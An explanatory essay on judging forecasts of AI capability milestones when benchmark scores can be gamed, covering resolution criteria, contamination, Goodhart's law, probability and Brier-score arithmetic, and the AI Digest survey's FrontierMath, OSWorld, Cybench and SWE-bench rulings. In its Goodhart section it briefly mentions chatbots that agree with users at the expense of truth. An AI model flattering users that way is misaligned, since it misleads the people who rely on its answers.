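# How to Judge Forecasts of AI Capability Milestones When Benchmarks Can Be Gamed

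## What does it mean to judge a forecast about AI capabilities?

A milestone forecast gives a probability or date for an AI system reaching a specified level of ability. For example, a forecaster might give a 30% chance that by the end of next year some system will solve school mathematics problems as reliably as a good teacher. Judging the forecast means comparing it, after the date has passed, with what happened. A rain forecast can usually be checked with a rain gauge, but for an AI forecast somebody has to decide what counts as solving the problems reliably. People often use a score on a benchmark, which is a standardised test for AI systems. A fair judgment then depends on how closely the score tracks the ability, and the companies that build AI systems have their own reasons for wanting high scores.

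### Forecasting questions

A forecasting question asks about a future event in terms precise enough that people can later agree on the answer. Metaculus, an online platform with thousands of forecasters, lists AI among its main subjects. Its users give probabilities, and the site combines them into a "community prediction", a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Once the outcome is clear, an administrator resolves the question, usually to Yes or No, and the forecasters receive scores. If reports conflict, or if a key assumption of the question no longer holds, the administrator can declare the question Ambiguous or annul it, and nobody gets a score. Other crowd-forecasting sites work similarly. GJ Open shows users how accurate they were and how they compare with the crowd, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. On a prediction market, people arrive at a probability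 by trading. They buy shares in an outcome when they think the price understates its chances, and sell when they think the price overstates them.

A survey that asks researchers when machines will be able to do some task produces milestone forecasts that can be scored against what happens, unlike an opinion poll about how worried people are. Bets can be scored too, but even plainly worded terms can turn out to be ambiguous. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether a restaurant would, by the end of 2021, regularly sell a dish made mainly of a cultured animal product for under $100. Juan Gil recounts in *types of specification problems in forecasting* that near the deadline it was unclear what counted as a restaurant, or as selling something regularly. An arbiter had to settle the bet, and was not certain afterwards that the ruling was correct.

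The forecast "AI will be good at mathematics" is much harder to judge than the restaurant bet. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Many people would say this made the forecast true. A sceptic could disagree because, as Nguyen (2026) notes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, systems able to solve research-level problems have also asserted that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* include a check named after the political scientist Philip Tetlock: a clairvoyant who could see the future should be able to say definitively whether the event happened. This forecast fails the check because the clairvoyant would first need to know what "good at mathematics" means.

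A forecast should have resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance that state what observation would make it true and what would make it false. A resolver (the person, panel or platform that rules on the outcome) then applies them. Metaculus compares the criteria to a legal contract and resolves questions by the written text whenever it can.

### Benchmarks, and what can go wrong with a score

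*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. Its example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems from 2021. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to write a short answer to each problem, and the metric is exact match, so an answer earns credit only if it matches the stored one. Someone forecasting in 2021 could have replaced "good at mathematics" with "scores at least 90% on GSM8K by the end of 2023", which would have left much less to clarify when judging whether the forecast came true.

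Exact match was the most common metric in the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, with 81.3% using it for at least part of the scoring. Other metrics give partial credit or rely on people or another language model to grade the answers. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This is a problem when a forecast depends on a threshold such as 90%, because the same system may score 89.6% on one run and 90.2% on the next.

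A score also depends on the scaffold and inference budget used with the model. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools, prompts, retries and memory during the test. The inference budget is the amount of computing the system may use to answer, including repeated attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates how a larger budget can substantially improve results on competition mathematics. Unless the criteria specify the scaffold and budget, they are chosen by the evaluator, meaning whoever runs the test and produces the score. The evaluator is often the system's developer, in which case the score is self-reported.

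A high benchmark score may not show that a model has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Psychologists call this the problem of construct validity. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 53.4% of the articles offered evidence on construct validity for their own benchmark. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) says that AI researchers mostly report results as if a score and a capability were the same thing. The two can differ in several ways.

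Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A model that has seen the answers can recall them, so its score overstates how well it could solve new problems. This can happen without cheating, because developers train on huge quantities of web text and benchmarks are often on the web. Most developers do not track or disclose the overlap, and contamination has affected even well-known tests such as the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

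A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so close to the highest reachable score that it no longer separates systems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. It adds that saturation is not bad in itself, because if the benchmark was valid, the systems may simply have mastered the task.

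Benchmark gaming is raising a benchmark score without a matching improvement in the underlying ability. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly, for any strategic action meant to improve a model's place on a leaderboard. The narrower sense is more useful for forecasting, because a higher rank earned by building a better model is not a problem for forecasters. The crudest form of gaming is deliberately training on the test answers. A developer can also pick training examples that closely resemble the test items, which has an effect similar to memorisation, according to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026).

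Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put all this into a small model. Write $s$ for a system's score and $q$ for its true quality. Then

$$s = q + \xi + \frac{\epsilon}{B}$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise, $B$ is the validity of the benchmark (the lower it is, the more the noise matters) and $\xi$ is systematic bias, any predictable wedge between score and quality. Running the test again averages out the noise. It does nothing about $\xi$, and that is the term into which contamination and gaming go. Milestone questions make this worse in a way that is easy to overlook. They typically ask whether *any* system has reached the threshold, so the system that settles the question is the top scorer, and picking the top scorer means picking partly for a large error.

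### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A number may track something you care about quite well until people are rewarded for changing the number. Then they will find ways to change it without changing the thing you care about. Nguyen gives the example of chatbots that agree with their users at the expense of the truth.

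The law implies a gap of unknown size between a benchmark score and the ability it is meant to measure, and this gap tends to widen as the pressure to raise the score grows. But the law is not a theorem, and effort aimed at a target often raises the score and the ability together. Nguyen also credits benchmarks with much of the field's progress because they give researchers an explicit target.

AI companies are under considerable pressure to score well on benchmarks. Scores go into press releases and regulatory filings, as Esposito and Zhang point out, and a high leaderboard rank goes along with commercial adoption. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) notes that benchmarks also influence funding decisions and the direction of research. Companies reportedly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top results on tests such as the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI (*Benchmarking is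 Broken*, 2025). Such spending is not necessarily gaming, but it suggests how much companies value a high score.

None of these motives involves forecasters, which sets AI milestones apart from the usual stories of manipulated bets. Gil quotes a story about a market on how many times the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week. The market counted the change in his total, so deletions lowered the result. Somebody tipped him a couple of hundred dollars on a livestream and promised more if he deleted a batch of tweets. He did, and at least one trader made 30,000 dollars. The bet itself created that incentive, so a platform could reduce the danger by keeping the stakes low. The motives for gaming a benchmark exist even when the forecast that depends on it carries no stakes and the developer has never heard of the forecast.

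### The capability and the criterion

The target capability is the ability the forecast is meant to be about, as distinct from the score used as a proxy for it. Let $E$ be the event that some AI system has the target capability by the deadline, and $C$ the event that the resolution criteria are met by then. Either event can occur without the other.

One error occurs when a system meets a forecast's criterion without having the capability the criterion was meant to test. Nguyen cites a study in which image classifiers recognised cows much more readily against grass than on a beach. Those classifiers would have scored well on a test made up of pasture photographs, and a forecast based on that test would have resolved Yes.

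The other error occurs when the capability exists but the criterion isn't met. In an example Gil gives from outside AI, traders on the exchange Tradesports bet on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did, but the contract required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which would not comment, so the contract resolved No. Similarly, a capable AI system can miss a criterion because nobody runs the test in time, or because it writes the right answer in a format that the scoring program rejects. In both kinds of error, the resolver may have followed the rules perfectly.

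How much do the errors matter to a probability? $C$ can come about together with $E$ or without it, and never both, so the probabilities of the two cases add up to $P(C)$. The chance of $C$ and $E$ together is the chance of $E$ times the chance of $C$ given $E$, and likewise for the other case. Hence

$$P(C) = P(C \mid E)\,P(E) + P(C \mid \text{not } E)\,P(\text{not } E)$$

Suppose a forecaster gives the capability a 30% chance of arriving, so $P(E) = 0.30$. If it arrives, she thinks there is an 80% chance that the benchmark will register it, so $P(C \mid E) = 0.80$. If it does not, she thinks there is a 25% chance that some system will still cross the threshold through contamination, gaming or luck, so $P(C \mid \text{not } E) = 0.25$. Her overall probability that the threshold is crossed is then $P(C) = 0.80 \times 0.30 + 0.25 \times 0.70 = 0.24 + 0.175 = 0.415$.

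| | Criterion met | Criterion not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability present | 0.240 | 0.060 | 0.300 |
| Capability absent | 0.175 | 0.525 | 0.700 |
| Total | 0.415 | 0.585 | 1.000 |

She should therefore answer 41.5%, even though she gives the headline claim a 30% chance of being true. The table also gives the probability that the capability exists after a Yes, which is 0.240/0.415, or about 58%. If gaming becomes more common and $P(C \mid \text{not } E)$ doubles to 0.50, $P(C)$ rises to 0.59, even though her expectations of the technology haven't changed. The probability that the capability exists after a Yes then falls to about 41%.

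The errors can also cancel. If $P(C \mid \text{not } E)$ is about 0.086, then $P(C)$ is 0.30, the same as $P(E)$, but the verdict is still wrong about the capability 12% of the time. So a criterion isn't necessarily good just because the two probabilities are equal.

### Scoring the forecast

Suppose the forecaster reports 0.30 anyway, because that is her honest view of the headline. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures the penalty for doing so. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Lower scores are better.

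The squaring is there for a reason. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* considers a simpler rule that awards forecasters whatever probability they gave to the correct outcome, and rejects it because it is not "proper", meaning that honesty is not always the best policy under it. Someone who believes 0.415 would expect about 0.514 points for saying so and 0.585 for saying zero. The Brier score has no such flaw. If the true probability of $C$ is $q$ and the forecaster reports $r$, her expected score is

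$$q(1-r)^2 + (1-q)r^2 = q(1-q) + (r-q)^2$$

The first term on the right does not depend on her report, and the second is zero only when she reports $q$. If $q = 0.415$ and she reports $r = 0.30$, her expected score is 0.256, compared with 0.243 if she reports $q$. Answering the headline therefore worsens her expected score by $0.115^2$, or about 0.013.

That penalty is small, and luck can easily hide it. If the question resolves No, her 0.30 scores 0.090, which is better than the 0.172 for the "correct" 0.415. With these numbers, the average difference would reach two standard errors from zero only after nearly 300 independent questions, so a forecaster could answer headlines for years without it showing in her track record.

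A published probability is a forecast of the resolution criterion, $P(C)$, at least if the forecasters have read the criteria and want a good score, but readers tend to repeat it as a forecast of the headline event, $P(E)$. Metaculus asks question writers to make the title match the resolution conditions, but a title has room for a phrase like "weakly general AI" and not for the tests that define it on the site. Someone who quotes the community's number for "general AI" has treated $P(C)$ as $P(E)$ without saying so.

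Getting back from one to the other means solving the formula for $P(E)$:

$$P(E) = \frac{P(C) - P(C \mid \text{not } E)}{P(C \mid E) - P(C \mid \text{not } E)}$$

A reader who sees 41.5% and shares the forecaster's view of the benchmark infers a 30% probability of $E$. A reader who trusts the benchmark more, and puts $P(C \mid \text{not } E)$ at 0.10, infers 45%. Neither can tell from the published figure who is right. Metaculus has a format for conditional probabilities, the "conditional pair", but both halves of a pair must be existing questions with a Yes or No resolution. $E$ is not such a question, and $C$ was needed because nobody knew how to write $E$ as one.

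## What must be written down before the forecast is made?

Anyone who writes a criterion to stand in for a capability has to pin down how somebody will later produce the score. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, puts everything a score depends on into one equation, which in simplified notation reads

$$s = h(\theta_{m,t},\, b,\, v,\, p,\, r,\, j) + \epsilon$$

Here $s$ is the score and $\theta_{m,t}$ is the ability of model $m$ at date $t$. The function $h$ converts ability into a score, and its shape depends on the benchmark $b$ and its version $v$. The score also depends on the protocol $p$ (the prompts and the scaffold), the inference budget $r$, and the judge $j$ (whatever marks the answers). The last term is noise. Costa calls the equation an accounting identity and does not fit it to data. A forecaster can use it as a checklist, because if the forecast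 leaves an item unspecified, two honest people can make different assumptions about it and disagree about whether the forecast came true.

A forecast should specify whether one model must reach the score or whether problems solved by different models count together. FrontierMath, a benchmark built by the research organisation Epoch AI, has several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems, the hardest of which are in Tier 4. A trader commenting on the question *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31* on Manifold, a prediction-market site, noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 38% of Tier 4, while all models taken together had solved 20 of the 48 problems, or 42%. On those figures, "AI can solve 40% of Tier 4" was true of the models as a group but not of GPT-5.4 Pro.

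The same model can score very differently depending on the protocol and the budget. OSWorld is a benchmark of everyday computer jobs, such as adding page numbers to a document. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025) lists several OSWorld results for OpenAI's GPT-5. It completed 48.8% of the tasks with an older scaffold and 62.6% with the paper's newer one. When the newer scaffold made ten attempts at each task and a model picked the most convincing attempt, it completed 69.9%. The forecast "GPT-5 will pass 60% on OSWorld" would be false by the first result and true by the other two.

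Versions cause trouble of a less visible kind. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, publishes a "time horizon" for each model: the length of software task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured with both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of its tasks. On a logarithmic scale the slope between the two was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Taken at face value, a doubling on the old version corresponds to a factor of $2^{1.206}$, or about 2.3, on the new one, and an eightfold rise becomes a twelvefold rise. A forecaster who extrapolated the old series perfectly would miss on the new one. (Seven systems are few, and the interval only just excludes a slope of 1, so the size of the stretch is uncertain.)

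The judge matters most where a language model grades the answers. Costa cites work in which the same answers got different scores when the researchers changed the judging model. The date in a criterion can mean the day a model is released, the day somebody tests it or the day somebody publishes the result. The date of the forecast matters too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that opened on 20 April 2026 and gave respondents a METR baseline of 1.5 hours, at 80% success. METR updated the benchmark on 8 May, while the survey was still open, so late respondents could start from a different number.

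Costa wants a published forecast to specify the target; the benchmark version and its link to any successor; the exact system, with its tools, judge and budget; the data behind the trend; how much the sources depend on one another; and a scoring plan that nobody can change afterwards. Most of the disputes below arose because someone left out one of these items, though the full list is a lot to ask of someone writing a question for a website.

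### Faults that have nothing to do with measurement

A question can also fail before anyone runs a test. An older classification of faulty AI questions starts with ambiguity, where a term has several meanings. The usual example is "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Another fault is underspecification, where the rules don't cover a possible outcome. Suppose a question resolves Yes if a journal article finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer errors than people do. If an article finds that it does so in human-resources meetings but does worse than people almost everywhere else, the criteria don't settle how the question should resolve.

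Other questions resolve clearly but are still flawed. If a government nationalised General Motors for reasons to do with car-making, a question about whether any state will nationalise an AI lab would resolve Yes, because the company has a self-driving research division. In the classification, this is a spurious resolution. Another fault is a trivial pathway, where something uninteresting decides the outcome. A forecast about superhuman play at the video game Angry Birds was mostly a forecast of whether anyone would fund a serious attempt, since there was little interest in the yearly competition. A threshold can also be badly chosen. "100% of jobs" may not be met until long after machines can do 99.999% of them, because of one peculiar job. Finally, some questions give forecasters an incentive to be dishonest. They have no reason to put more than the minimum probability on the world ending,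 because nobody would be left to collect the reward if they were right.

A benchmark criterion removes most of the ambiguity but does little about the other problems. In the terms of the previous section's table, a gamed score is a spurious resolution and raises $P(C \mid \text{not } E)$, while a benchmark that nobody runs on the best systems is a trivial pathway and lowers $P(C \mid E)$.

### The FrontierMath question, clause by clause

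At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a site that publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, invited people to forecast the coming year. One question asked for the best performance by an AI system on FrontierMath as of 31 December 2025. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* reproduces the question's unusually thorough rules and resolves according to AI Digest's ruling.

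The opening clause fixes the benchmark and the deadline but leaves out the version. A trader asked what would happen if Epoch AI added a fourth tier. Eli Lifland, one of the organisers, replied that the original problems would count, and that he would make a best guess from public information if he could not get separate scores for them. The answer was sensible, and it mattered because Epoch AI did add Tier 4 in the summer of 2025. But the version lock, the clause that ties a forecast to one named version, was in a comment thread.

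The survey's next rule is that a system counts only if it operates under "realistic deployment constraints" and has no systematic unfair advantage over the humans in the survey's section on human performance. For OSWorld, those humans were computer science students, who completed 72.4% of the tasks. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reproduces the survey's background text, which for FrontierMath includes only the opinion of three Fields medallists and an olympiad coach that the problems are exceptionally hard. Nobody had sat the test under stated conditions, so a resolver had no human conditions to compare with the system's.

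The most interesting clause says that the computing for a task may cost no more than the wages of a human doing the same task to the same level. This is reasonable, since a system that needs a fortune in computing to match a graduate student has not replaced the student. The organisers soon had to apply the limit, because OpenAI announced its o3 model during the survey, with FrontierMath scores of about 8% and 25% that they took to reflect different amounts of computing. A trader asked how the question would resolve if it closed then. On Manifold the organisers guessed that o3 had cost $20 a problem at 8% and $10,000 a problem at 25%, and that a human would cost $200 and $1,000 a problem at those levels. By these guesses, o3 was ten times cheaper than a human at the lower score and ten times more expensive at the higher one. If the logarithm of cost rises in a straight line with the score,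 the two costs are equal halfway between, at 16.5%, close to the 16% that the organisers gave.

They later decided that an Epoch AI employee's remark about the cost of the evaluation probably referred to the total rather than the cost per problem. They also dropped an allowance for FrontierMath problems being harder than those of another test. These changes lowered the estimated machine costs to $7 and $1,200 and moved the crossing point, and therefore the answer, to 24%. Doubling the assumed human wages would have raised the original answer from 16.5% to about 19%. The formula can be applied mechanically, but every input was a guess, and OpenAI had not published the most important one.

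By contrast, the ban on pass@k is a rule that a resolver can usually apply from a published methods note. Under pass@k a system makes $k$ attempts at a problem, and a program that knows the right answer gives credit if any of them is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of credit is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A system that is right one time in ten gets credit about 65% of the time if it has ten attempts and any correct answer counts. The organisers ruled this out because mathematicians have to submit a single answer without an answer key to help them choose it. Under majority voting, the system also makes many attempts, but it submits its most common answer and needs no key. Lifland considered this fair within the wage limit, because people try several approaches too.

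The same reasoning led to different rulings on other benchmarks. RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that 0 means no improvement on the starting code and 1 matches an expert's reference solution. Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7 RE-Bench tasks* allows pass@k because the human participants could also see their scores as they worked. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the organisers rejected o3's 71.7% because it was the best of five attempts, and a working engineer does not have the hidden tests needed to identify the best one.

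Under the contamination clause, the resolver will adjust or disqualify a score if there is evidence that contamination substantially raised it. The clause is a safeguard only if the resolver can get that evidence. Binksmith and colleagues note that OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and had the problems and solutions, except for a held-out set of 50. That access alone doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them. To invoke the clause, a resolver would need either the developer's training records or a gap between the score on the 50 held-out problems and the score on the rest, with some assurance that the two sets were equally difficult.

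Fifty problems would reveal only a large gap. At a true success rate of 40%, the standard error on 50 problems is $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6/50}$, or about 7 percentage points, so chance alone could move the score roughly 14 points in either direction. A ten-point gap caused by contamination could easily go unnoticed. Even if a resolver found a gap, the clause doesn't define "substantially" or include a formula for the adjustment. Letting the resolver act is useful, but a forecaster could not have predicted from the text what the resolver would do.

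### The survey's results

The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents, who could skip any question. Epoch AI published the analysis. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. They were fairly junior, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. They were not a representative sample of any group, but some had strong forecasting records. The figures in brackets are the starting scores the survey showed after the o3 announcement. Cybench consists of tasks from professional hacking competitions.

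| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Resolution | Forecast minus resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points |

Epoch AI concludes that the forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks, and intervals from some of them support this. For each benchmark, between 127 and 149 people gave an interval they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. The share of intervals that contained it ranged from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified.

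The FrontierMath row makes the respondents look more accurate than they were, though. According to Epoch AI, the median before the o3 announcement was around 30% too low and the median after it was around 10% too high. Pooling the two groups produced a forecast within a point of the actual score. The starting scores are also less reliable than they look. The 71.7% for SWE-bench Verified is the pass@5 result that the organisers refused to count. The 24% for FrontierMath comes from OpenAI's own test, while the 40.7% comes from Epoch AI's, where o3 scored 18.7% at most. On Cybench, the organisers told respondents that the record was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. If respondents had added the same 27 points to the correct figure, their median would have been 72%, which would have halved the survey's biggest error.

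The reasons respondents gave show that many were forecasting the criterion rather than the capability. Some expected low reported scores on Cybench, and so a low $P(C \mid E)$, because publishing a high score would invite scrutiny. Others expected high scores on SWE-bench Verified because developers tune their models specifically for that benchmark. Neither reason answers the question "how good will AI be at this?", because both are about developers' behaviour.

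Outside the benchmarks, the record was worse. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. Respondents gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise and a 65% chance that the model autonomy rating would, and both did. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would rate a model "High" on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. In May 2025 the organisers wrote that this question would resolve Ambiguous because OpenAI had rewritten its framework, but in the final results it resolved Yes. The change gave a forecaster who had said 30% a Brier score of 0.49 instead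 of no score.

### How much the resolution choices mattered

Epoch AI's analysis first gave the OSWorld result as 66.3%. A later edit raised it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecaster's error from 6.3 points to 12.6. The system is not named in the edit, but the number matches one that Simular (2025), a company that builds computer-use agents, announced on 16 December 2025, two weeks before the deadline. Simular's project log also lists a score of 69.9% from 2 October, so two public results had beaten 66.3% by the end of the year.

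It also raises the question of whether the wage limit applies. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues got their 72.6% from ten attempts at each task, five by GPT-5 and five by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 chose among them without an answer key, so this is not pass@k. A single attempt with GPT-5 took about 35 model calls. The students in the human comparison typically needed two minutes, which would cost a dollar at $30 an hour. If the wage limit applied here as it did to FrontierMath and RE-Bench, the some 350 calls for ten attempts would have had to cost less than a third of a cent each.

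On RE-Bench the question specified the original seven tasks, and the 1.13 is Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of them. If $a$ and $b$ are its unknown scores on the other two, the average that the question called for is

$$\frac{5 \times 1.13 + a + b}{7}$$

If the model made no progress on either missing task, its average across all seven tasks would be 0.81. If the missing tasks were the two with the most room for improvement, and the model reached the estimated ceiling on both, the average would be 1.53. The forecast of 1.1 would have been exactly right if the model averaged a little over 1.02 on the two tasks. The forecast could therefore have been much too high or much too low despite the near-perfect match in the table, although scores close to those on the other five tasks seem more likely than either extreme. Epoch AI adds that newer models might have done better than Gemini 3 Pro if somebody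 had tested them.

The Cybench result has a similar flaw. The organisers had promised to use the 40 tasks in the original paper. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, points out in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that Anthropic had set up only 39, of which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32. Its score on all 40 would have been 80% or 82.5%, depending on whether it solved the missing task.

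All this does not much change the verdict that the median forecasts were "mostly right", though RE-Bench is in doubt. Across the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the average miss was 8.5 points with the first OSWorld figure and is 10.1 with the second. With either figure, the medians were too low on average, and Cybench was the worst miss.

A detail that hardly matters in a survey of medians can decide a forecast with a threshold, which is the form milestone forecasts usually take. Suppose the question had been whether an AI system would match the human score on OSWorld, 72.36%, by the end of 2025. At 66.3% the answer is No and at 72.6% it is Yes, so someone who had said 30% would get a Brier score of 0.09 in the first case and 0.49 in the second. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues followed common practice and left out eight tasks that need Google Drive credentials, so they ran 361 tasks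 while the students did 369. Counting the missing eight as failures lowers the system's score from 72.6% to 71.0%, which changes the answer back to No.

### What the 2026 survey changed

The organisers ran the survey again for 2026, with entries open until 25 January. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* outlines the survey, and Manifold again copied the questions. The FrontierMath question moved to Tier 4, and its criteria fix several of the gaps. If Epoch AI releases an updated Tier 4 of comparable difficulty, as it has since done, the update counts. The 2025 ruling favoured the original problems instead, but this time the rule is written into the criteria. The resolver may include a model released in 2026 but tested only after New Year, provided that the late test gave it no unfair advantage. The criteria name Lifland as the person with the final say. In 2025 he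 stayed anonymous on the leaderboard because he was also deciding the resolutions.

There is now a procedure for calculating the wage limit. The resolver first estimates what it would cost to have humans solve each problem and ranks the problems by cost. If the system solved 40%, the resolver adds up the costs of the cheapest 40%, then adds the cost of the most expensive problem in that group once for every problem the system failed. For example, if ten problems would cost $100, $200 and so on up to $1,000, and the system solves four, the cheapest four come to $1,000 and the six failures add $400 each, so the system's entire run may cost up to $3,400. Two people with the same cost estimates will now get the same limit, but they still have to estimate what a mathematician would charge for problems that perhaps no mathematician has attempted under test conditions. The wording of the contamination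 clause has not changed since 2025.

Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, by contrast, openly leaves room for judgment. Epoch AI computes the index from 37 benchmarks. If it revises the method in a way that changes what the scores mean, the resolver may convert them or declare the question ambiguous. Forecasters know about this risk in advance, but they can't tell which option the resolver will choose.

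The most exact rule of all is in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* A model counts if it set a record when it came out. The resolver takes the record-setters from the twelve months up to the latest one, fits a straight line to the logarithm of their time horizons against the date, and computes

$$\text{doubling time} = \frac{\ln 2}{\text{slope}}$$

These terms are unambiguous, but several traders still misread them and calculated the answer from the first and last values of the year rather than from a fitted line. Suppose five record-setting models appear at three-month intervals and the horizon rises from 5 hours to 20. If it climbs steadily, the doubling time is 6 months. If it barely moves until the last model, the fitted line is flatter and the doubling time is about 7.5 months, which would fall in a different answer bracket.

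### Exact rules and what people wanted to know

A resolver could follow the METR rule exactly and still not answer the question people meant to ask. Early in 2026 a trader worked out that if METR never published another measurement, the resolver would use the seven record-setters from the year before Claude Opus 4.6, the newest model at the time, and get 3.7 months. A question about the pace of progress in 2026 would have resolved mostly on models from 2025. Another trader noticed that METR's version 1.1 had raised the figures for late 2025, which would make growth in 2026 look slower than it was.

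Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* records a rude word from prediction markets, "rulescuck", for someone who foresees events correctly but loses the bet on a technicality. Adding conditions to a criterion creates more of these technicalities. Long criteria also put off readers, and a forecaster who skims them answers the question in the headline rather than the one the criteria define.

The AI Digest survey used long criteria for FrontierMath, with clauses on wages, fairness, pass@k and contamination. A shorter Manifold question from the same period settles FrontierMath thresholds by the top score on a named leaderboard. That score was 40.7% on 21 December 2025, the same figure the survey reached. The short rule would also have prevented an argument among traders on a second Manifold market about whether to count a 32% that OpenAI had measured itself. One agreement is weak evidence, because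 the clauses are meant for unusual cases, such as a developer spending a million dollars on a record, and a leaderboard rule leaves those decisions to whoever runs the leaderboard. Still, it is some evidence that naming a source helps more than adding a page of conditions.

Some of the drift comes from wanting answers that a program can check. FrontierMath answers have to be things such as numbers or matrices, so the benchmark cannot require a proof. According to the post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, OpenAI's o3-mini could get that 32% and still do worse on proof problems than the writer had in ninth grade. Other models wrote gold-medal olympiad solutions within months, but FrontierMath still doesn't test proof-writing. Epoch AI also says that a solver can sometimes guess a FrontierMath answer from an informal argument, although the survey had described the problems as guessproof.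 The organisers chose RE-Bench as an indicator of how much AI will speed up AI research, but Epoch AI notes that its tidy tasks with quick feedback are quite unlike real research on millions of lines of code. A score of 1.13 can therefore settle the forecast without establishing how much AI will speed up that research.

Cotra wrote her predictions for 2026 in ordinary language and deliberately set no exact inference budget. She predicted, for instance, that AI would be able to organise a child's birthday party for about twenty guests, but would not be able to write from scratch a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. She argues that a system usually either fails at any realistic budget or succeeds at a small fraction of the human cost, so the exact limit rarely matters. This is a good argument for tasks well inside or well outside a system's reach, but a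 weaker one for tasks at the edge. FrontierMath was at the edge for o3, which scored 8% or 25% depending on the effort.

Cotra's loose wording made her prediction about the mathematics paper hard to score. By the summer of 2026 she had decided it was clearly wrong, because AI systems were proving dozens of theorems. When she tried to score it, she reports in Planned Obsolescence, she found it more ambiguous than she had assumed.

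Question writers often have to choose between a rule that is easy to apply and one that stays close to the question's purpose. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Anyone with the invoice can apply that rule, but the amount is unrelated to what a person would charge. AI Digest ties its limit to human wages, but the organisers needed two attempts and several guesses to apply it to a single model. A question writer can use the fixed amount as the rule and state the purpose in a sentence next to it. This sentence wouldn't affect how the question resolves, but readers could see when the rule's result didn't fit the purpose.

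## Can a public benchmark still settle a forecast once models have seen the answers?

The 2025 survey's question about SWE-bench Verified resolved at 80.9%, the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Less than two months after the deadline, OpenAI, which had built the benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it and asked other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. Many of the tasks that models still failed had tests that rejected correct solutions, and models had seen some of the answers in training. Faulty tests lower scores and seen answers raise them, so 80.9% could understate or overstate ability.

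### How answers reach the training data

Each task in SWE-bench began as an ordinary repair to one of 12 open-source Python projects. For example, a user reports a bug in Django, a popular framework for building websites, in a public thread on GitHub, the site that hosts the project's code. A contributor writes a fix, adds some tests and submits both as a "pull request". The maintainers accept it and describe the change in the release notes for the next version. All of this is public and useful for teaching a model to program, so AI developers train on it. SWE-bench turned these repairs into test items in 2023, when the answers were already on the web.

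Once a benchmark is published, its questions and answers can reach training data in more ways, because people copy the items, discuss them and post what their models answered. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the report published with the model), Anthropic describes searching its training data for questions from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. It found rephrased questions, official solutions and answers written by models, all of which had survived its attempts to remove them.

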